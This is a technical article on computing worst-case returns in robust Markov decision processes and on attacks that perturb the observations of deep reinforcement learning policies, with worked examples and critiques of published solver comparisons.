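The return depends on the kernel through the inverse of I − γP^π. Recomputing an inverse from scratch is slow, but the Sherman–Morrison formula gives the new inverse directly when the change has rank one:

(M + xyᵀ)⁻¹ = M⁻¹ − M⁻¹xyᵀM⁻¹ / (1 + yᵀM⁻¹x).

Here M is I − γP̂^π, and its inverse D is the nominal occupancy matrix. Averaging b over the policy's actions gives one number per state, b^π(s) = Σₐ π(a | s) b_sa. The perturbation adds γb^πkᵀ to M, so x is γb^π and y is k. Multiplying by the starting probabilities on the left and the rewards on the right gives

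penalty = γ (d · b^π)(k · v) / (1 + γ k · c), where c = Db^π.

The visits d and the values v are both nominal. The adversary chooses b and k to maximize the ratio. Here b must be non-negative with length at most β, and k must have length at most 1 and entries that sum to zero.

The numerator multiplies a visit term by a value term, as the gradient does, and the denominator accounts for feedback. The entry c(s) is the discounted amount of perturbation the process encounters from s onwards. If the shift moves the process towards states with much more perturbation ahead, k · c is negative, so the denominator drops below 1 and the penalty grows.

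The next step requires the denominator to be positive. It equals 1 when b is zero and changes continuously as b grows. It could reach zero only if I − γP^π had no inverse, which cannot happen for a valid transition kernel with γ below 1.

### Binary search on the penalty

Maximising a ratio directly is awkward, but testing whether it can exceed a given number λ is easier. Since the denominator is positive, the penalty exceeds λ for some b and k exactly when

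γ (d · b^π)(k · v) − λγ k · c > λ.

The left side is k multiplied by a vector that depends linearly on b. For a given b, the best k points along that vector after its mean has been subtracted, and the left side is then the vector's length. The test becomes F(λ) > λ, where

F(λ) = max ‖E_λ b‖ over permitted b, and E_λ = γ(I − 11ᵀ/S)(vdᵀ − λD)H.

The matrix H averages over the policy's actions, and I − 11ᵀ/S subtracts the mean. The value F(0) is the largest drop in return under a linear approximation. The earlier calculation compared random kernels against this same quantity.

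The true penalty is greater than λ if F(λ) is greater than λ, and smaller if F(λ) is smaller. For rewards between 0 and 1, the penalty lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so the algorithm evaluates F at the midpoint of this range, discards the half that cannot contain the penalty, and repeats. When γ = 0.9, this locates the penalty to within 0.001 after 14 rounds.

The preprint's lemma gets the inequality backwards, stating that F(λ) exceeds λ when λ is above the penalty. The lemma's proof and the main algorithm use the correct direction. A second listing, in the appendix, incorrectly compares F(λ) with a small tolerance instead of λ.

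### An example with two states

Suppose there are two states and one action, and every transition probability is 0.5. The first state has reward 1 and the second has reward 0. Each state is equally likely at the start, γ = 0.9, and the radius is 0.1. The nominal values are 5.5 and 4.5, so the nominal return is 5, and the process makes 5 discounted visits to each state.

Both rows of E_λ are multiples of (5 − λ, 5 + λ), with opposite signs. For λ up to 5 neither entry is negative, so the best b points in the same direction, and

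F(λ) = 0.09√(25 + λ²).

The search begins with limits of 0 and 10.

| λ tried | F(λ) | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.636 | penalty is lower |
| 2.5 | 0.503 | penalty is lower |
| 1.25 | 0.464 | penalty is lower |
| 0.625 | 0.454 | penalty is lower |
| 0.3125 | 0.451 | penalty is higher |
| 0.46875 | 0.452 | penalty is lower |

In this case the equation F(λ) = λ also has an exact solution, λ = 0.45/√0.9919 = 0.4518. The worst-case return is 4.548. The linear approximation F(0) gives a penalty of 0.45, and the rectangular hull, which allows each row its own full 0.1, gives 0.636.

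The worst kernel lowers the probability of moving to the good state by 0.045 in the good state's row and by 0.054 in the bad state's row. The adversary changes the bad state's row more because the perturbed process spends more time in that state.

(A program that followed the misprinted lemma or the appendix listing would raise λ at every step until it reached 10. It would then report a return of −5 for a process with no negative rewards.)

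The method also reproduces the earlier Frank–Wolfe result for the machine with a shared budget. The budget of 0.1 corresponds to an L₂ radius of 0.141, for which the equation F(λ) = λ gives a penalty of 1.11 and a return of 7.483.

### Clipping the eigenvectors

With two states, the maximisation over b is trivial because E_λ has rank one. In general, E_λ can have rank up to S − 1, and each round of the search must maximise ‖Ab‖, where A = E_λ, over non-negative lists b of length at most β.

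Without the sign condition, this would be a textbook problem. The maximum is β times the largest singular value of A, and the best b points along the leading eigenvector of AᵀA. But an eigenvector can have entries of both signs, and a negative b_sa makes no sense as a distance. Kumar and colleagues therefore repair the eigenvectors:

1. Compute all the eigenvectors eᵢ of AᵀA, each of length 1, and their eigenvalues mᵢ.
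2. Flip the sign of any eigenvector whose negative part is longer than its positive part.
3. Set the remaining negative entries to zero and rescale the result to length 1. Call it gᵢ.
4. Score each one by mᵢ(eᵢ · gᵢ), pick the highest score, and report β‖Agᵢ‖.

For example, (0.8, 0.36, −0.48) becomes (0.912, 0.410, 0). The overlap eᵢ · gᵢ between the two vectors is 0.877, which is also the length of the positive part before rescaling. The algorithm checks every eigenvector because clipping may remove much of the leading one but leave another with a slightly smaller eigenvalue unchanged.

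The squared lengths of the positive and negative parts add up to 1, so after step 2 the positive part has a squared length of at least one half. Expanding g₁ in the eigenvectors gives

‖Ag₁‖² = Σᵢ mᵢ(g₁ · eᵢ)² ≥ m₁(g₁ · e₁)² ≥ m₁/2.

For every unit vector b, ‖Ab‖² is at most m₁, with or without the sign condition. Clipping the leading eigenvector therefore achieves at least half of the maximum ‖Ab‖², or about 71 per cent of the maximum ‖Ab‖. If A has rank one, clipping gives the exact maximum.

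The paper's proof for the vector chosen in step 4 assumes a score that squares the overlap, but the algorithm uses the plain overlap. The guarantee still holds. The chosen vector's score, mᵢ(eᵢ · gᵢ), is at least m₁(e₁ · g₁), and both overlaps are at least 1/√2, so mᵢ(eᵢ · gᵢ)² is at least m₁/2.

### What clipping does to the reported penalty

Kumar and colleagues prove that the error in the return halves with each round, but their proof assumes that F(λ) is computed exactly. Clipping can only lower the computed value. The search may then discard the half that contains the true penalty and settle on a lower penalty.

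The size of this error has a limit. Let λ* be the true penalty, h the denominator of the ratio at the worst kernel, and λ̂ the value at which the search settles. The clipped estimate at λ̂ is no more than λ̂, so F(λ̂) is at most √2 λ̂. Putting the worst b and k into the definition of F shows that F(λ̂) is at least hλ* − (h − 1)λ̂. Combining the two gives

λ̂ ≥ λ* h / (h + 0.414).

For small perturbations, h is close to 1, so the reported penalty is at least about 71 per cent of the true one. In the two-state example, h is 0.992. If feedback is strong and h is 0.5, the guarantee drops to 55 per cent.

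### In what sense the method is global

Kumar and colleagues describe the spectral method as global, in contrast to SLSQP, which can get stuck. The spectral method needs no starting point, so it gives the same answer every time. But clipping is a heuristic, and it can miss a substantial part of the penalty without violating the guarantee above.

A fast, exact replacement that works for every matrix is unlikely to exist. Finding the largest value of xᵀWx over non-negative vectors x of length 1 is called non-negative principal component analysis, and *Average-Case Integrality Gap for Non-Negative Principal Component Analysis* (2020) notes that it is NP-hard for general W. Here W is AᵀA, which has no negative eigenvalues, but the problem is still NP-hard under this restriction. Adding a large enough multiple of the identity matrix to any W removes its negative eigenvalues and raises xᵀWx by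 the same amount for every x of length 1, so the best x stays the same.

Gillis and Kumar (2014) reach the same problem from data analysis in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*. They approximate a matrix A by the product of a column whose entries can have any sign and a row with non-negative entries, and prove that finding the best such product is NP-hard. For a row x with Euclidean norm 1, the squared error left by the best column is the sum of the squared entries of A minus ‖Ax‖². Minimising the error therefore means maximising ‖Ax‖.

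Some special cases are easier. For large random symmetric matrices, an algorithm called approximate message passing comes close to the best non-negative vector. *A Geometric Perspective on Polynomially Solvable Convex Maximization* (Han, Li and Li, 2026) shows that a version of the problem that also limits the number of non-zero entries can be solved in polynomial time when the rank r is fixed. The method solves on the order of nʳ smaller problems, where n is the number of entries in x. For policy evaluation, n is the number of state-action pairs and r can be S − 1, so the method is practical only with a few states.

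(Kumar and colleagues also suggest mixing two or three eigenvectors before clipping, and state that mixing two is exact for a matrix of rank two. That is true if the weights can have either sign. The formula they print allows only positive weights and can miss the maximum.)

### Why the sign condition is unnecessary

The problem is hard only because b must be non-negative. The paper keeps this condition throughout, but its formulas imply that a tester can drop it. The argument below is an inference from those formulas, not a result that Kumar and colleagues report.

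For any b of length at most β, with signs of any kind, and any permitted k, the rows of P̂ − bkᵀ sum to 1. The distance of this array from P̂ is the length of b times the length of k, which is at most β, so the array is in the ball. If every array in the ball is a real kernel, the return of P̂ − bkᵀ cannot be below the worst-case return. Allowing mixed signs then adds candidates to the search, but none with a lower return than the worst kernel, so the largest ratio stays the same.

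The binary search then works with

F̃(λ) = β × (largest singular value of E_λ)

in place of F(λ). The reasoning that led to the test F(λ) > λ never used the signs of b, so F̃(λ) exceeds λ exactly when λ is below the true penalty. Computing a largest singular value is a standard task that needs no clipping.

The gradient of the return also shows this. At the worst kernel P, which lies on the surface of the ball, the perturbation must point directly against the gradient. Once each row's mean is subtracted, the gradient is the product of the visit term d_P(s)π(a | s) and a value term. So b is proportional to the visit term, which is never negative. In the two-state example, the worst kernel produces 4.548 discounted visits to the good state and 5.452 to the bad one, and the adversary's limits for the two rows are in the same ratio.

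This is consistent with the hardness results. F(λ) may be hard to compute and can differ from F̃(λ), but both always fall on the same side of λ, and the search depends only on which side that is. In the two-state example with λ = 7, the leading eigenvector has mixed signs and F̃(7) = 0.774 differs from F(7) = 0.764, but both are far below 7.

With the condition dropped, no kernel in the ball has a penalty above λ whenever F̃(λ) is at most λ, so the upper limit of the search gives a certified lower bound on the worst-case return. The lower limit comes from a kernel the method has found, and each round halves the gap between the two limits. With clipping, the upper limit no longer gives a certified bound, although Kumar and colleagues list the leading eigenvalue as an upper bound on the clipped problem.

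The published method finds the eigenvectors of a matrix with SA rows and columns, which takes time proportional to S³A³. Computing the largest singular value of E_λ from E_λE_λᵀ, which has only S rows and columns, takes time proportional to S³. With eight actions, each round takes about 1/512 of the work. If the argument is right, evaluation over a small L₂ ball takes polynomial time, as it does for L₁.

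### When the ball contains impossible kernels

Everything above depends on the small-radius assumption. A perturbation within the ball lowers one probability the most when it spreads the lost mass evenly over the other S − 1 entries in the row. The probability then falls by β√((S − 1)/S), or nearly β when there are many states, so the assumption holds only if every nominal probability is at least that large.

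This condition is demanding because the smallest probability in a row with S entries is at most 1/S. For 128 states that bound is 0.0078, so no nominal kernel of that size satisfies the assumption at a radius of 0.01. Kumar and colleagues used 128 states and a radius of 0.01 in one of their tests. In their 2023 paper on policy gradients, they acknowledge that they generally ignore the limits on individual probabilities in practice, and that the set "may include absurd models" as a result.

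The violation may not matter much. If the policy in such a test uses all 1,024 rows equally often, the worst perturbation changes a typical entry by only about 0.00003. A tester can check by looking for negative entries in the array P̂ − bkᵀ that the singular-value method returns. If there are none, the array is a real kernel with the lowest return in the ball, so the answer is exact. Otherwise, the result is still a certified lower bound, because the ball includes all the permitted kernels.

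Both statements hold only if I − γP^π is invertible for every array in the ball, including arrays that are not valid transition probabilities. This is guaranteed if γ(1 + β√S) < 1. With S = 100 states and γ = 0.9, the radius β can be up to 0.011.

### Transitions with probability zero

The error can be large when some nominal transition has probability zero, because no positive radius then satisfies the assumption. For example, suppose the machine is never repaired: it keeps working with probability 0.9, and once broken it stays broken. Its nominal return from the working state is 5.263. With the same radius as before, 0.141, the worst real kernel lowers the probability of staying in the working state to 0.8, which reduces the return to 3.571.

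The spectral method instead puts almost the whole budget on the broken machine. It gives a broken machine a probability of about −0.1 of returning to work and 1.1 of staying broken, and reports a return of 0.955. No valid transition probabilities could give a return this low, since a working machine earns 1 on the first step alone. In this case I − γP^π stays invertible throughout the ball, so 0.955 is still a valid lower bound, but it overstates the penalty by a factor of 2.5.

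Kumar, Levy and colleagues call these forbidden transitions in *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Their example is a grid world where an agent can move only one cell at a time, so a perturbation should not let it jump across the grid. They require the perturbation to be zero wherever the nominal probability is zero. For rectangular sets this is a small change, because the adversary can still solve each row separately, using only the states that row can reach.

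For the coupled ball, the method relies on every row shifting in the same direction, and this requirement rules that out. Agents in opposite corners of the grid can reach different cells, so their rows cannot shift in the same direction. The worst perturbation no longer has the form −bkᵀ with a single k, and the Sherman–Morrison formula for a rank-one change doesn't apply. The requirement also doesn't prevent a large enough shift from pushing small positive probabilities below zero.

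If the inverse exists throughout the ball, a tester with such a kernel can still use the singular-value search to get a lower bound. Running a local solver with the zeros held fixed gives an upper bound. For the machine that nobody repairs, only one probability can then change, so the local solver finds 3.571 immediately. On a grid world with thousands of entries, the two bounds may be far apart.

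## Solvers compared on the same problems

Kumar and colleagues ran four solvers on the same evaluation problems and gave each the same computing time. The adversary could choose any kernel in an L₂ ball around the nominal one. The solvers were:

- SLSQP, searching over rank-one perturbations −bkᵀ
- the binary search on the penalty, with clipped eigenvectors in each round
- random sampling of rank-one perturbations
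- random sampling of whole kernels

They generated the nominal kernel, the rewards and the policy at random, with eight actions, γ = 0.9, a uniform starting distribution and a radius of 0.01. They varied the number of states, and ran further tests at radii of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.005. They scored each solver by the penalty it found, so a higher score means a more harmful kernel.

SLSQP did slightly better than the spectral method on average, but Kumar and colleagues judged the spectral method more reliable because SLSQP sometimes stopped at a much smaller penalty, repeatedly so at radius 0.005. Both kinds of sampling did worse than both solvers. In a plot of progress over time, the spectral method reached its final value quickly, SLSQP approached the same value gradually, and random sampling improved only logarithmically.

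The sampling result is the most secure of these because it matches what the geometry of high-dimensional balls predicts. The comparison between SLSQP and the spectral method is harder to use. The text gives neither the average difference nor the number of failed runs, so a tester can't tell how often an SLSQP run goes badly wrong, only that it can. If SLSQP still came out ahead on an average that includes bad failures, its successful runs must have beaten the spectral method by more than that average suggests.

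Two details of the set-up are unclear. The first is the number of states in the progress plot, which is 128 in the caption but 8 in the text. This matters for the random sampling curve, because a million random kernels would reach about 22 per cent of the largest possible drop in return with 8 states, but only 1.3 per cent with 128. The second is how the preprint uses SLSQP. In the main text it searches directly over b and k, but the appendix treats it as a variation of the binary search, in which SLSQP would compute F(λ). A direct search that fails reports a penalty that is too small, while a binary search can permanently discard the correct half of the range after a single bad round.

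### How hard the random problems were

A rough calculation suggests that these problems were too easy to reveal differences between good solvers. The calculation is based on the penalty formulas and assumes that each row of the kernel consists of uniform random numbers rescaled to sum to 1, rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, and the policy picks all eight actions equally often.

Under such a kernel, every state leads to nearly the same mixture of next states. The values of two states therefore differ by little more than their immediate rewards, which have a standard deviation of about 0.102 after averaging over eight actions. Each of the S states gets about 10/S discounted visits. The first-order formula gives a penalty of

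0.9 × 0.01 × (10/√(8S)) × (0.102√S) ≈ 0.0032.

The number of states cancels out. The nominal return is about 5, so the adversary can lower it by less than 0.1 per cent.

The matrix E_λ in the binary search is the sum of a rank-one term and a term proportional to λ. When λ is close to the true penalty, the second term is less than 0.5 per cent of the first. The leading eigenvector then has no negative entries, so clipping leaves it unchanged and the spectral method is as accurate as its binary search. Even at a radius of 0.1, the second term is about 4 per cent of the first.

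The first-order formula needs no search, and at radius 0.01 it should be within 0.5 per cent of the true penalty. It would have been a useful fifth entry, because a solver's extra computation is only worthwhile if its estimate is more accurate than the formula's.

If this estimate is right, clipping cannot explain why SLSQP did slightly better. The stopping rule is a more likely cause. The preprint's appendix lists a tolerance of 0.001, about a third of the penalty. The binary search reaches this tolerance after 14 rounds, when the range is still 0.0006 wide, about a fifth of the penalty. Six more rounds would narrow the range to 0.3 per cent of the penalty.

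### A trap for SLSQP

Kumar and colleagues attribute SLSQP's failures to local optima. Their penalty formula has one that a solver could easily reach. The penalty is proportional to (d · b^π)(k · v), where d holds the nominal visits and v the nominal values. If k · v is negative for the starting direction k, the perturbation moves the process towards better states. Any positive b then increases the policy's return, so the solver shrinks b towards zero.

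Once b is zero, changing k has no effect and raising any entry of b would make the penalty negative, so the solver stops and reports a penalty of zero. A random direction points the wrong way half the time, although the solver can still avoid this outcome if k reverses before b reaches zero.

Escape is harder when the radius is small, because the gradient with respect to k is proportional to the size of b, so k turns slowly, and b has less distance to cover before it reaches zero. This could explain the repeated failures at radius 0.005, as could SciPy's default stopping rule. Its precision goal of 0.000001 is absolute, and the penalty at that radius is about 0.0016, so a run that progresses slowly may stop early. The preprint tests neither explanation.

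A tester can easily avoid the trap by reversing k whenever k · v is negative, or by starting SLSQP from the first-order solution, where b is proportional to the visits d(s)π(a | s) and k is proportional to v minus its mean. On the random problems described above, that starting point is already almost the worst case.

### The matrix subproblem

Each round of the binary search has to find the largest value of ‖Ax‖ over non-negative vectors x of length 1. Kumar and colleagues tested this step separately, on square matrices whose entries were independent standard normal numbers. They compared the best of 10,000 random vectors, the clipped eigenvectors and SciPy's general-purpose *minimize* function. They used one random seed and one laptop. The table shows five of their eight sizes.

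| n | Random: value | Random: seconds | Spectral: value | Spectral: seconds | Minimiser: value | Minimiser: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.10 | 0.12 | 4.45 | 0.0007 | 4.46 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 11.95 | 0.31 | 16.44 | 0.001 | 17.19 | 0.28 |
| 200 | 15.74 | 0.44 | 22.1 | 0.004 | 23.68 | 2.1 |
| 500 | 24.46 | 0.83 | 36.56 | 0.209 | 38.47 | 43.49 |
| 1,000 | 33.91 | 1.38 | 51.64 | 0.171 | 54.25 | 313.6 |

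At n = 1,000, the spectral method reached 95 per cent of the minimiser's value and ran about 1,800 times faster. Its lowest result was 93 per cent of the minimiser's value, at n = 200. Random search did little better than a single vector chosen without using A. For a matrix like this, one such vector typically gives a value of about √n, which is 31.6 at n = 1,000, and the best of 10,000 gave 33.91.

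The preprint compares the three methods only with one another, so it doesn't show how close they came to the true maximum. *Non-negative Principal Component Analysis* (Montanari and Richard, 2014) proves that for large matrices of this kind, which are square with standard normal entries, the maximum approaches (1 + 1/√2)√n, or about 1.707√n. At n = 1,000 this is 54.0, so the minimiser's 54.25 is very close to the best possible answer. It can exceed the limit slightly because the maximum for a single finite matrix varies a little around that limit.

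The preprint is inconsistent about SciPy's minimiser. It says that the minimiser gives the exact solution here, but its four-solver comparison warns that SLSQP is local and can get badly stuck. The two are probably the same algorithm, since SciPy uses SLSQP by default for problems with constraints. It was nearly exact on these matrices, but it isn't guaranteed to be exact on others.

The spectral method's 95 per cent also depends on the matrices. For a large matrix with normally distributed entries, the leading eigenvalue of AᵀA is about 4n and the average eigenvalue is n. The leading eigenvector has about as many negative entries as positive ones, so after clipping and rescaling, about half of the vector's squared length lies along that eigenvector and the rest is spread over the others. The squared value is then about 4n/2 + n/2 = 2.5n, so the value is about 1.58√n, or 50.0 at n = 1,000.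 Checking the other eigenvectors as well raised the result to 51.64. The method is proven to reach at least 71 per cent of the maximum, and the table does not rule out matrices on which it does that badly.

Policy evaluation produces quite different matrices. When the search is near the answer, the matrices in the random evaluation problems are almost rank one, and clipping is exact for a rank-one matrix. In the early rounds they are not close to rank one, but an error of 5 per cent doesn't change the search's result there. At λ = 5, for example, F(λ) is about 0.02 at most, so even a poor estimate leads to the right conclusion. The table therefore probably understates the spectral method's accuracy on the problems in the main experiment.

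In other environments it could overstate it. If the process moves slowly between groups of states and γ is 0.99, the second term of E_λ can reach about a third of the first at the same radius, even when the policy uses all eight actions equally. Errors from clipping could then affect the rounds near the true penalty.

### What the speed figures measure

The factor of 1,800 is rough. The spectral method took 0.209 seconds at n = 500 and 0.171 seconds at n = 1,000, even though finding all the eigenvectors of a matrix twice as large takes about eight times as much arithmetic. Something other than problem size must have affected at least one of these times. At n = 500, the factor is only about 208.

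The minimiser may also have run without an exact gradient, since Kumar and colleagues mention giving it only an objective, constraints and a starting guess. SciPy would then have needed about 1,000 extra evaluations of ‖Ax‖ to estimate each gradient at n = 1,000. The exact gradient, AᵀAx/‖Ax‖, takes only two matrix-vector multiplications to compute. Supplying it would save a good deal of time but would not make SLSQP fast, because the solver's own calculations also grow steeply with n.

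A stronger competitor already existed. Montanari and Richard analyse a version of approximate message passing for matrices that need not be symmetric. It works as follows:

1. Start with a vector of ones.
2. Set any negative entries to zero, rescale the vector and multiply it by A.
3. Subtract a correction based on the previous pass.
4. Rescale the result, multiply it by Aᵀ and subtract a second correction.
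5. Repeat from step 2, then clip and rescale the final vector.

For large normal matrices, the algorithm provably gets as close to the maximum as desired, and the number of passes it needs for a given accuracy does not grow with n. At n = 1,000, each pass takes about two million multiplications. On these matrices, the algorithm should find a higher value than the spectral method, possibly in less time. The proof doesn't cover arbitrary matrices, so the algorithm's performance on policy evaluation would need a separate test.

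A speed-up on a subproblem also tends to be smaller in the full calculation. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports this for rectangular sets. Its fast method gains less over general solvers on a complete robust Bellman update than on the projection problem inside the update, partly because the general solvers can use a better formulation of the complete update. The same could happen here, because a solver that searches directly over b and k doesn't need to solve the matrix subproblem.

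The paper also sets a good example for reporting times. For each problem, it samples 100 state-action pairs at random and reports the median update time, which is much less sensitive to one odd measurement than a single timing. The competitors include three commercial solvers and an earlier specialised method by Ho and coauthors, which is competitive on small problems but up to 30 times slower on the largest.

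### The conference version

All the experimental results above come from the preprint. Kumar and colleagues published a version at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and its abstract no longer includes the claim that experiments show a large advantage over brute-force methods. It focuses instead on the algorithm for L₁ balls, whereas the experiments used L₂ balls. This change of emphasis is not evidence that the experiments were wrong, but the new abstract adds no support for the ranking of the four solvers.

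### A fairer test

A fairer test would have every solver output a kernel. The same program would then check that each kernel lies in the uncertainty set and compute its return by solving the linear system. This matters for the binary search because the λ it reports need not equal the penalty of any kernel it has found. The check would also detect a solver that gains a little by slightly exceeding its budget.

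Each solver would get the same total time, and SLSQP would use any time left over for restarts, which the preprint does not mention. If half of all random starts got stuck at zero, ten independent starts would all fail about once in a thousand problems, and most of the spectral method's advantage in reliability would disappear. Repeating the spectral method gains nothing, but any spare time could be used to run SLSQP from the kernel it finds. The results should include the number of failures as well as the average, with failure defined in advance, for example as a penalty below 90 per cent of the best one known.

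The test should begin with small problems whose answers are known. Several examples from earlier sections would do, and each exposes a different mistake.

| Problem | Worst-case return | Wrong answer to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, all probabilities 0.5, L₂ radius 0.1 | 4.548 | −5, from the misprinted binary search |
| Machine with a shared budget, starting in the working state | 7.483 | 7.188, from treating the states separately |
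| One unknown ξ between 0.2 and 0.7 | 0.456 | 0.576, from descent starting at the nominal value |
| Machine that is never repaired, L₂ radius 0.141 | 3.571 | 0.955, from allowing negative probabilities |

The spectral method can't enter the third problem, because the permitted kernels there do not form a ball.

Larger problems can have known answers too. With Grand-Clément's tour construction, a tester can draw a tour through n vertices first and then add other edges to hide it. The worst-case return is then 1/(1 − γⁿ) by design, or 1.138 for 20 vertices and γ = 0.9. For rectangular sets, the robust Bellman equation gives the worst-case return at any size. Grand-Clément also gives a simple check for a proposed kernel. The kernel is worst for every starting distribution exactly when one ordinary Bellman update under that kernel leaves the robust values unchanged. Several kernels can pass,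 so a test should compare returns, not kernels.

The structured environments should include grid worlds, queues and repair problems. Unlike random dense kernels, these have many impossible transitions, and the process may move slowly between regions. Impossible transitions break the small-radius assumption behind the spectral method, and slow movement makes the first-order formula less accurate. The comparison should also include the Frank–Wolfe method and Langevin dynamics, which Li and colleagues tested on grids, because they can handle coupled sets that are not balls.

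No solver is likely to perform best on every type of set. Li and colleagues note that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can reach accuracy ε on every coupled polyhedral set in time polynomial in the problem size and log(1/ε). The binary search needs a number of rounds proportional to log(1/ε), but only for a ball and only if each round computes F(λ) accurately enough. A comparison should therefore report results separately for each type of set, since an overall average would depend mainly on which problems the tester included.

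Finally, each result should give the lowest return found and a certified lower bound. For a ball, the binary search can supply both if it uses the largest singular value in place of the clipped eigenvectors and the inverse it relies on exists throughout the ball. For other coupled sets, the rectangular hull gives a lower bound, though often a loose one. If SLSQP finds a return of 4.997 and the certified bound is 4.996, no other solver can improve on SLSQP by more than 0.001. That difference is negligible next to a return of 5 but is about a third of a penalty of 0.003. If the bound is 4.2, a tie between all the solvers is weak evidence that they found the lowest return, because they may all have missed the same bad kernel.

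## Perturbed observations and neural policies

All four solvers in that comparison searched over transition kernels. Tests of neural policies usually leave the environment unchanged and alter what the policy observes. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gave this problem its standard form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. The policy acts on an altered observation ŝ of the true state s, and ŝ must belong to B(s), the set of observations permitted in s.

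The worst-case return from s, v(s), satisfies

v(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) [R(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)].

This is the robust Bellman equation, except that the adversary chooses an observation instead of rows. Each state has its own B(s), so the problem is rectangular and the earlier results apply. A worst adversary exists, and finding it means solving an ordinary decision process in which the adversary's actions are the altered observations.

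With a small table of states, a computer can solve this exactly. A simulated four-legged robot called Ant has a state of 111 numbers, and a video-game image has thousands of pixels, so no table can hold the answer and testers have to approximate it. (Nobody has shown that the spectral method applies to these problems.)

The 2020 paper also bounds the penalty without a search. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the policy's action probabilities in a state and in a permitted observation of it, and let R_max be the largest reward in absolute value. The penalty is at most 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] R_max D. At γ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, this is about 19,800 D. Returns in such a problem lie between −100 and 100, so the penalty cannot exceed 200. The bound is therefore useless once D exceeds about 0.01, and in practice testers rely on attacks.

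### Two ways of being local

When an attack searches locally for a single perturbed observation by following a gradient from the true one, it may miss the most harmful observation in B(s).

An attack can also be local in time, choosing the observation that does the most harm at the current step while ignoring later attacks. Suppose a policy stops with probability 0.5, earning 6, and otherwise continues. If it continues, it earns 10 with probability 0.8 and otherwise nothing. Its expected return without discounting is 7. By altering observations, the adversary can set the probability of continuing anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9, and can lower the probability of then earning 10 from 0.8 to 0.4.

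Continuing is normally worth 8, so a short-sighted attack makes the policy stop more often. It also attacks the second choice, and the return is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8. But continuing is worth only 4 when the second choice will be attacked, so the worst adversary makes the policy continue more often, for a return of 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2. The short-sighted attack finds a penalty of 1.2 instead of the true 2.8, even though it searches each step perfectly. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses a problem with this structure to prove that an attack that lowers the probability of the best action can miss the worst adversary.

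### What each attack optimises

Random noise optimises nothing. The tester draws a permitted change at every step and records the total reward.

The maximal-action-difference attack picks the observation that changes the policy's action probabilities the most, measured by relative entropy. It needs only the policy and ignores rewards. The difference is smallest when the perturbed observation ŝ equals the true observation s, so the gradient there is zero and plain gradient ascent starting from s would never move. Zhang and colleagues therefore add noise to the search, as in Langevin dynamics.

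Critic-based attacks use a critic that estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. Starting from the true observation, the attack repeatedly changes the altered observation ŝ to lower Q(s, π(ŝ)), keeping s fixed at the true state. An earlier version minimised Q(ŝ, π(ŝ)), which values the action as if the agent were really in state ŝ. Zhang and colleagues found the corrected version more successful. Many training methods learn only the value V(s) of a state. Minimising V(ŝ) then finds an observation that looks like a dangerous situation, but the policy may still respond to it with a good action.

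The robust Sarsa attack trains a new critic on trajectories from the fixed policy. The training loss includes a penalty for large changes in Q after small changes in the action, because the attack needs a smooth critic to get useful gradients. The learned Q-values include future rewards, but they assume that the policy is not attacked in later steps.

Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained an adversary to lower the policy's return over the whole episode. The adversary is a neural network that receives the true state and outputs a change to the observation, which is clipped to the permitted range. They trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, using the negative of the policy's reward as the adversary's reward. This method needs no gradients from the policy under test.

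In Sun and colleagues' method, PA-AD, a "director" trained by reinforcement learning chooses how the policy's action probabilities should change. An "actor" then uses the policy's gradients to find an observation that shifts them as far as possible in that direction. Sun and colleagues prove that at least one worst adversary always makes the largest possible shift in its chosen direction, so the director only has to choose directions. For a deterministic policy, it chooses a target action. An Atari game has at most 18 actions, so this task is far smaller than choosing a change for every pixel.

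### The two-state example

Sun and colleagues compared these objectives on a problem with two states, three actions and γ = 0.8. In the first state, the policy takes the actions with probabilities 0.215, 0.429 and 0.356. The adversary may move these probabilities by a straight-line distance of up to 0.2, but it cannot change the policy in the second state. The paper plots the outcome. The table gives the returns for a start in the first state, calculated from the rewards and transitions listed in the paper.

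| Objective | Return |
|---|---|
| No attack | 1.561 |
| Largest action difference | 1.688 |
| Lower the most likely action | 1.594 |
| Raise the lowest-valued action | 1.411 |
| Lowest average Q | 1.380 |
| True worst case | 1.379 |

Sun and colleagues report that the action-difference attack and the attacks on the best and worst actions all miss the worst case, while PA-AD finds it. The first two objectives in the table even help the policy. Relative entropy grows fastest when a rare action becomes rarer. Here the rarest action is also the worst, so the action-difference attack nearly stops the policy from taking it. Minimising the average Q does almost as much harm as possible. Only one state is under attack, so a longer horizon can add little.

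### The first measured returns

Zhang et al. (2021) and Sun et al. (2021) attacked the same four policies, which were trained with PPO to make simulated robots move forward. The perturbation size is the most that any one number in the rescaled observation may change. The scores are undiscounted total reward per episode, averaged over 50 episodes.

| Robot (perturbation size) | No attack | Random noise | Critic | Action difference | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | PA-AD |
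|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (0.15) | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Testing Ant with random noise alone would give a penalty of 426, but PA-AD shows that the worst-case penalty is at least 8,267. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah the critic attack did less harm than random noise. PA-AD and the other attack trained over whole episodes did the most harm on all four robots, although PA-AD was not always the stronger of the two.

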